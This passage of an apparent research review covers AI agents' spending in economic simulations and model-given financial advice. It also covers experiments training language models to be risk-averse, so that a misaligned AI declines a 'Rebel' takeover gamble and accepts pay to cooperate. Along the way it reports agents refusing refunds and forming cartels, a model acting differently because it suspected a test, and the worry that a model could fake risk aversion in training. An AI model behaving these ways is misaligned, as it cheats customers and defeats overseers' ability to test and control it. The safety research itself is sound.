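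All this behaviour is a way of acquiring money. If agents were scored on payouts instead of balances, and refunds counted as payouts, refusing a refund would be less attractive. Agents would still gain from a cartel, because they could pay out its profits like any other money.

### A random grant in a simulated town

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes 100 language-model agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 registered businesses. Nobody scores the agents on their wealth. They work shifts, buy things and talk to each other, and some own a business and can set its prices and wages. The program records every transaction, so the researchers could follow money between accounts.

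Twenty-four hours into a two-week run, the simulated government gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each. Each grant was about a fifth of the median agent's wealth in comparable runs. The other 80 agents lived in the same town and faced the same prices, so the change in the wealth gap between the two groups shows what happened to the grant. Regmi and colleagues repeated the experiment nine times with different random draws.

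After 60 hours, the agents still held 99.8% of the grant, and after 311 hours they held 96.7%. This implies a marginal propensity to consume of 3.3%. In a direct comparison of purchases, agents with a grant spent 2,096 rupees on average in the period after it, and the others spent 1,896. The difference of 200 rupees is 4% of the grant. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

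Regmi and colleagues cite a range of 0.2 to 0.5 for people, meaning that households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. The agents spent only 4%, but the gap partly reflects the length of the experiment. It lasted 311 hours, or 13 days, while studies of people usually measure spending over a quarter or longer. If the agents had kept spending at the same average pace for 13 weeks, they would have spent 23% to 28% of the grant, which is within the human range, though nobody knows whether they would have kept that pace. People also often spend a good part of a windfall soon after it arrives, whereas these agents spent almost nothing in the first 60 hours.

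Spending slowly isn't necessarily a mistake, either. The agent in the earlier example, with a 30-year horizon and no bequest, starts by spending 5.6% of its wealth a year, so it would spend only about 0.2% of a windfall in 13 days. The agents in the town spent their grant quickly compared with that plan.

There may also have been little for the agents to buy. The town's businesses list 3,981 items, but the only purchasing action Regmi and colleagues name is buying food. An agent that already eats enough has little use for another 5,000 rupees' worth of meals. Agents without a grant spent about that much in a month. A real household with the same windfall could repair a roof, pay off a debt or go on a trip.

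The result also comes from a single model, Qwen3.8-27B, and another model might have responded to the grant differently. When the researchers replaced it with gpt-oss-20b in runs without a grant, median wealth fell by 23%. Actions such as buying and working also failed about twice as often, so the fall may be due more to poorer tool use than to a greater tendency to spend.

Money also built up in the town's businesses. When the researchers raised the arrival rate of tourists twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but total wages rose by only 3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Wages' share of revenue therefore fell from 90% to 20%. Owners could have raised pay or prices, but they changed only about 0.3% of the prices on their menus, and the price-setting action accounted for about 18 of the roughly 28,000 actions in each run. This looks more like inaction than a decision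 to keep the money.

Agents' wealth rankings changed more in longer runs. The correlation between agents' starting and final ranks was 0.96 after two weeks, 0.83 in runs of 12 weeks, and 0.75 in a single run of 26 weeks. Testing a grant over these longer periods, which the researchers did not do, would be the most useful extension of their experiment.

### Advice to save more and spend less

Language models also influence how people spend their money. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied what would happen if people followed a model's advice throughout their lives. They had about 1,000 American adults describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. They simulated people with realistic incomes, job losses and investment returns. At each age, they matched a simulated person with a request from someone in a similar position,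 filled in the simulated person's figures and sent the request to GPT-5.2. A second language model turned the reply into amounts to save, spend and invest.

The advice would bring most people closer to the textbook life-cycle model. Many of the people surveyed had saved very little, whereas almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 by the age of 30. Saving more is probably good advice for those who had saved little.

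But GPT-5.2 recommended amounts that people in a standard life-cycle model would choose only if they were unusually patient, with a higher discount factor than is usually assumed. It also advised retired people to draw down their savings too slowly, and it often suggested round numbers and fixed withdrawal rules. A rule that withdraws a fixed share of the remaining savings can keep spending low for life, whereas Merton's agent with no bequest spends a rising share of its wealth as it nears the end of its life.

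GPT-5.2 recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss, even for people with enough savings to avoid them, though its advice wasn't simply to hold as much as possible. In the textbook model, people draw on their savings at such a time, which is one of the main reasons for having them.

Part of the problem was what people wrote in their requests. When Choukhmane and colleagues used a more structured request, with full financial details and an explicit reference to life-cycle planning, the advice produced steadier spending and relied less on simple rules. Retired people who ask for help may not say whether they want to leave money to their children, so a model could be allowing for a bequest they didn't mention. Results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, so the pattern isn't limited to one company's models.

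This study measured the advice models gave, and a model that advises saving might still spend freely from its own account. In CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 spent more than a third of its cash in a month, which shows how much the task can affect a model's spending.

### Why models might hold on to money

The models may have learned the habit from text. Personal finance books and websites often advise people to build an emergency fund, live within their means and withdraw a fixed percentage in retirement. The round numbers and simple rules in GPT-5.2's advice fit this explanation well, as does the similarity between models from different companies, which probably learned from much of the same material. Later training could have had the same effect if the people who rated the answers preferred cautious ones. The study can't separate these two sources.

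Learned advice is a weaker explanation for the grant experiment. The agents who received money may have continued their routine without considering whether to spend it. In comparable runs, the agents attempted about one purchase each per day, and 13% of those attempts failed. Regmi and colleagues also found that agents kept using an action for inviting others to talk, although it failed 97% of the time and thousands of error messages explained why. Such agents may not react to a larger bank balance either.

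Other tests also show inertia. In the original Vending-Bench, models used their tools less and less as a run went on, and some stopped restocking the machine. In the run with the highest net worth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from storage, so its stock piled up. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones manage a full year much better, but the software they run in still affects their performance. When Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in CEO-Bench through standard coding tools instead of their own simpler program, both models took fewer actions per simulated day and earned less.

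Thrift and inertia would lead agents to respond differently to a loss. If the government took 5,000 rupees from an agent, a thrifty agent would cut its spending to rebuild its savings, while an inert one would spend as before. Researchers could run this experiment in the same town with few changes. They could also tell agents in the prompt that the grant is theirs to enjoy. In a similar test that Regmi and colleagues suggest but did not run, reminding business owners that they can raise wages might be enough to get money circulating.

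Caution could also lead an agent to keep cash, especially where running out of money ends the simulation. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a company's finances for 132 simulated months. A company that ran out of cash scored zero, however well it had done before, and only 16% of runs lasted to the end. Under such a rule, a large reserve can be precautionary saving and may be the best policy. Claude Opus 4.7 also risked bankruptcy in CEO-Bench, and went bankrupt in one of its three runs. In its best run, it acted cautiously and lasted all 500 days but used up most of its cash.

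In November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported a more unusual kind of caution in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), which summarised a post by Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2. The model, which ranked 12th on Vending-Bench 2, suspected it was being tested and remembered details from the paper about the original benchmark. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for a test question. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Its suspicions were partly right, since the benchmark does include suppliers who cheat or go bankrupt. If a model holds back because it thinks the situation is artificial, its behaviour in a simulation may be a poor guide to how it would handle a real account.

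Inertia and a lack of things to buy seem the most likely reasons the agents in the town kept their grants. Learned habits better explain the financial advice, and the risk of bankruptcy probably matters most in the business simulations. These judgments draw on separate studies with different models and tasks, and no experiment has yet compared the three explanations directly.

### Goals in a prompt and the missing payout score

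In the business tests, agents get the goal of a high balance from their prompts. In AutoVend, for example, the goal is to maximise net assets at the end of the run. The researchers didn't use the scores for training, so these results can't show how training on final wealth would affect a model.

The town and the financial advice come closer to revealing habits that models bring with them, because the models there were not instructed to aim for a high balance. Neither shows which part of the models' training produced those habits, or whether a reward for spending would change them. The households in the previous section learned from such a reward, but they were small networks with no knowledge of language.

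None of these business benchmarks has a version that scores payouts. The newest, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has models start real businesses and also compares them on profit. Adding a payout score to an existing simulation would be fairly simple. In Vending-Bench 2, for instance, the agent could send money to an owner's account but not withdraw it. Each month it could earn points equal to the natural logarithm of one plus the dollars it sent that month, with no points for its final balance. Twelve monthly payments of $1,000 would then earn 82.9 points, while one payment of $12,000 would earn 9.4.

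Researchers could run the same models under the current score and this one, stating the relevant goal in each prompt. Under this score, a capable model that followed its instructions should build up the business first, then make regular payments while keeping enough cash for stock and refunds, and pay out the rest before the year ended. If it finished with a large balance, the stated goal could not be the reason. The researchers could promise to cover unexpected bills, to see whether caution was the cause, or remind the model each month that it could make a payment, to test for inertia.

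## Training language models to value extra resources less

Unlike the business simulations, two recent experiments changed the models' weights. They trained the models to choose between gambles as if each extra dollar were worth less than the one before. Neither experiment gave the models anything to spend, so the results show how much the models value extra money but provide little direct evidence about hoarding. They are still the closest controlled evidence on whether training can change a language model's attitude to resources.

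### An upper limit on the value of wealth

Both experiments follow a proposal by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). Thornley also co-authored both experiments. The proposal deals with misaligned AI systems, which have goals their developers didn't intend. Such a system might try to seize resources, and its developers could offer to pay it to cooperate instead. If it valued every dollar equally and thought it had an even chance of taking over everything, they would have to offer it more than half of everything. But if the value it placed on extra money fell quickly as it got more, a small payment could be enough.

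Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Here α (alpha) sets how fast extra dollars lose value, and w is the agent's wealth, meaning its net worth plus the present value of its expected future payments. Utility never rises above 1. With α at 0.01 per dollar, utility is 0.63 at $100, 0.98 at $394 and 0.99995 at $1,000.

Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing the agent unlimited wealth and otherwise leaves it with nothing, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it $394 if it cooperates. Cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), or 0.5001, so the agent narrowly prefers to cooperate. If it were 90% sure of being paid, $82 would be enough. For an agent that discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 today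 is worth about the same as a permanent wage of 11 cents a day.

Whether the agent accepts the deal depends much more on how likely it thinks a takeover is to succeed, and how likely it thinks humans are to pay, than on the amount of money. If it thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay, no payment is large enough. Forethought accepts that the proposal would not restrain a system almost certain of winning. It expects more benefit from earlier, weaker systems, which developers could pay to reveal their own misalignment or to do safety research.

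Many values of α would work. At 0.000001, the agent is almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, and the same deal costs about $3.94 million. If α is too high, petty theft becomes attractive. At 0.1, a 99% chance of stealing $10 is worth 0.63 to the agent, while a 51% chance of $394 is worth 0.51. At 0.01, the theft is worth only 0.09.

CARA also makes training easier. A CARA agent's choices between gambles don't depend on its wealth, so a developer can work out the right answer without knowing how much the agent already has.

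### Learning from small gambles

Developers can't safely offer a model control of the world to see whether it declines. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues therefore tested whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with imaginary prizes of up to $100. In the test questions, the safe option ("Cooperate") gave a better chance of a modest sum, and the risky one ("Rebel") had a far higher average payoff.

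| Method | How it works | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to imitate worked answers that apply the CARA formula | 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but in some questions several options are equally good | 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns from pairs of answers, with the CARA answer marked as better | 52% |
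| Activation steering | Researchers adjust the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights | 39% |

An earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gave a starting rate of 2.45% and rates of 65%, 67% and 46% for the three training methods. It said steering performed poorly on Qwen, so the steering figure seems the least settled. The researchers found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in Gemma and Llama models.

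The prizes in the test span 98 orders of magnitude, but with α at 0.01, $1,000 has almost the same utility as the whole world. Above $1,000, a model can mostly ignore the size of the prize and compare the chances of loss, which makes the test less demanding than the range suggests. Even so, the best versions took the risky option about 30% of the time. At that rate, a model making ten independent choices would stay safe in all ten only about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned caution isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

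### Training a cautious character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a "constitution" instead of using gambles with correct answers. It was a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements, such as "I am content with enough". The list also included the CARA formula, with α = 0.01, and a commitment to follow a user's risk preferences when handling that user's money.

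One copy of each model, the teacher, had this text in its prompt. A second copy, the student, did not have the text and answered 960 open-ended questions, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid but less secure one. For each token (a word or part of a word) the student wrote, the program compared how likely the two copies were to write it, and adjusted the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

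The researchers trained two Qwen and two Gemma models on 12 versions of the constitution. The table shows the share of safe choices in gambles like those of Zhang and colleagues, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. It somewhat overstates how well character training works, because it uses the best of the 12 versions for each model.

| Model | Before training | Constitution in the prompt | Character training | Best method trained on gambles |
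|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 86% | 39% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 87% | 86% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 88% | 91% | 89% |

All four models could play the cautious character when prompted, but only the Gemma models fully learned it through training. They changed little over the first few million tokens and then improved sharply, so a shorter run would have looked like a failure. Describing the model as a certain kind of agent worked better than giving it procedures to follow, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

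Dhoot and colleagues then tested the models on four new question formats, in which the model chose inside a longer document, through a software tool, with the chances described in words, or by dividing a budget. The character-trained Qwen models chose as a CARA agent would in 90% and 95% of cases on average, while the gamble-trained versions reached at most 57% and 50%. For the Gemma models, the best gamble-trained versions did better than the character-trained ones, with 85% and 83% against 77% and 75%.

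The Qwen students may have done so much better here than on the menus of gambles because they could calculate at length. They typically wrote thousands of tokens in the budget task, whereas the instructions for the menus asked for brief thinking and a one-label answer.

The Gemma-4-31B student typically wrote two tokens and put nothing into any gamble. In a separate test, it rejected all 64 favourable gambles that a CARA agent would accept, although it had accepted them all before training. It also scored 100% in the three formats where the safe option was always right, but it could have done so either by judging the risks well or by refusing every gamble. Its teacher accepted all 64 gambles when given the same constitution, which suggests that the training caused the problem, not the constitution. An agent that behaved this way would probably refuse worthwhile investments.

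The researchers also asked the models about other attitudes. These are averages over all 12 versions:

| Model | Wealth-seeking answers, before and after | Preference for immediate reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72%, 70% | 55%, 68% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79%, 77% | 33%, 72% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 71%, 74% | 25%, 43% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81%, 80% | 7%, 26% |

Training made most of the models much less willing to gamble for money, but not noticeably less likely to say they wanted money. The questions about wanting wealth may not measure greed well, though. On Gemma-4-31B, a comparison character with the line "There is no such thing as enough for me" lowered wealth-seeking answers to 27%, while another who looks after a small-town mineral collection raised them to 93%.

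The rise in preference for immediate reward is more consistent. On Qwen3.8-27B, some of it may come from the training method, since training on the mineral collector character also raised the figure to 53%. On Gemma-4-31B, training on that character left the figure at 6%. If the preference carried over to behaviour, it would act like a higher discount rate and lead an agent rewarded for payouts to spend sooner.

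### Why a limit on wealth gives no reason to spend

An agent that has $1,000, cares only about its wealth and has an α of 0.01 would gain just 0.00005 in utility from another $1,000, so it has almost no reason to take a risk for more. But paying out $500 would lower its utility by 0.007 and bring it nothing in return, so it keeps the money. By contrast, an agent with a logarithmic reward for spending pays money out but still gains from acquiring more.

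Forethought doesn't intend wealth to be the agent's only goal. The agent could value following instructions, or even making paperclips, and use money to do that. Its attitude to risk would then determine which gambles it took, and its other goals would determine when it spent the money.

If such agents are paid, they could save their wages and gradually gain control. Forethought replies that the payments are small and that very risk-averse agents would hardly invest in risky assets. Merton's mathematics supports the second point. With the asset returns used earlier, an agent with this utility for final wealth would never hold more than $125 in the risky asset, however rich it became, but it could still save without limit in the safe one. Ten cents a day, saved for 30 years at 2% interest, comes to only about $1,500. But Forethought recommends paying every running copy of a model, and a million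 copies would together receive over $36 million a year.

Training a model on choices about money might also teach it to care about money. Forethought concedes that AI systems with no desire for resources might be better, but doubts that developers can build them, because many training tasks reward a model for acquiring resources. It therefore proposes shaping that desire instead.

### Combining the two rewards

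The following calculations are theoretical, since neither experiment trained a model to make payouts. The simplest combination adds a reward for payouts to the bounded utility of wealth. Suppose that on the last day an agent earns 0.0001 points for each dollar it pays out, plus 1 − e^(−0.01w) for the wealth w it keeps. It should keep a fixed reserve of $461 and pay out the rest, whether it has $1,000 or $1 million. But because the reward for payouts is linear, the agent again prefers a 50% chance of a vast fortune to any modest payment, so the combination loses the bounded utility's protection against risky schemes.

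Limiting both the reward for keeping money and the reward for paying it out creates a different problem, because the agent keeps a larger share when it has more money. If paying out p dollars earns 10 × (1 − e^(−0.01p)), the agent keeps $385 of $1,000 but $4,885 of $10,000. The two rewards flatten at the same rate, so the agent keeps half of any further money and pays out the other half.

A better design rewards only payouts, up to a limit. The agent then pays out everything by the end, like Merton's agent with no bequest, and extra wealth is worth little to it because the reward is limited. With a single payout date, it would choose between gambles exactly as the CARA agent does. With 12 monthly payouts and no growth or discounting, it could spread its money over the year, and the price of the deal would rise from $394 to about $4,720.

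Developers would have to fit α to the size of the fund. If α is 0.01, an agent that already pays out $10,000 a month gets almost no extra reward for paying out $20,000, so training would do little to stop it from keeping the other $10,000.

They could also reward the agent for payouts from the fund it manages and make it risk-averse about its own resources. The agent would then have little to gain from moving the fund's money into its own account, although it could still gain from acquiring more for the fund. The constitution used by Dhoot and colleagues already separates a model's money from its user's.

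### Giving models what they cheaply want

Developers could also satisfy a model's preferences instead of changing how much it values extra resources, as Alex Mallen proposes in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. If a model mainly preferred high scores on its tasks, developers could guarantee it a nearly perfect score unless they caught it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work.

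To set the guaranteed reward, developers would offer the model a choice between that reward and, for example, a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wanted most. They would adjust the reward until the model was roughly indifferent. The model would then have little to gain from subversion, at least for wishes that are cheap to satisfy.

Mallen warns that a satisfied model might try less hard, and that any more ambitious goals it has could then influence its behavior more. Finding out what a model wants is also difficult. Mallen tried the procedure twice on Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly denied having such preferences. It reluctantly chose a donation to GiveDirectly in one run and rejected both options in the other. Even if the method works, it gives a model no reason to pay out money it doesn't need.

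### Objections to training for risk aversion

The trained models chose between imaginary sums, and they might behave differently with a real account. The test with a software tool comes closest to real conduct. The character-trained models made the CARA choice in 90% to 100% of cases in that test, but no money was at stake there either. Forethought suggests training on real gambles, such as $4 for certain against an even chance of $10, and letting the model decide how to use its winnings. That would also show whether risk-averse models spend or save. A cheaper test would be to repeat the grant experiment in the simulated town with the character-trained version of Qwen3.8-27B, the model its agents ran on.

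Risk aversion could also make models less useful. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty already makes them more risk-averse. A 10% higher ethics score lowered a model's risk tolerance by 2% to 8%, and this caution affected its economic forecasts.

The CARA target is far more cautious than most businesses would want. One test question gives a choice between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. Both gambles lose $70,000 otherwise. The CARA agent takes the first, although the second is worth about $665,000 more on average.

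Forethought replies that the caution should apply only to the agent's own resources. Hedge funds design traders' pay so that people who are careful with their own money take suitable risks with the fund's, and developers could do the same for AI agents. Experimental support for this reply is mixed. On questions about a user's money, the best Gemma-4-12B student made the cautious choice 57% of the time, up from 23%, while the best Gemma-4-31B student barely changed. General knowledge scores stayed within 1.5 percentage points of their original level on average.

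The most serious objection is that risk aversion learned in training may fail when the stakes are real and very high. A model with ambitious hidden goals could pretend to be risk-averse during training, and Forethought accepts that this would defeat the method. But it thinks risk aversion is easier to instil than good goals, because the rule is simple and developers can always tell which choice to reward. It also thinks a model with the wrong goals is still safe to deal with if it pursues them cautiously.

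A capable agent might also decide that it is absurd to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything. Forethought answers that CARA preferences are consistent, and that a CARA agent which rejects a gamble once will also reject a long series of independent gambles like it. This is a good reason to think the preference could last once a model has it. It is less clear that training can reliably instil the preference, since the best versions of Qwen3-8B still chose to rebel in about 30% of cases. The largest model in either experiment has 31 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the models that lead the business benchmarks have.
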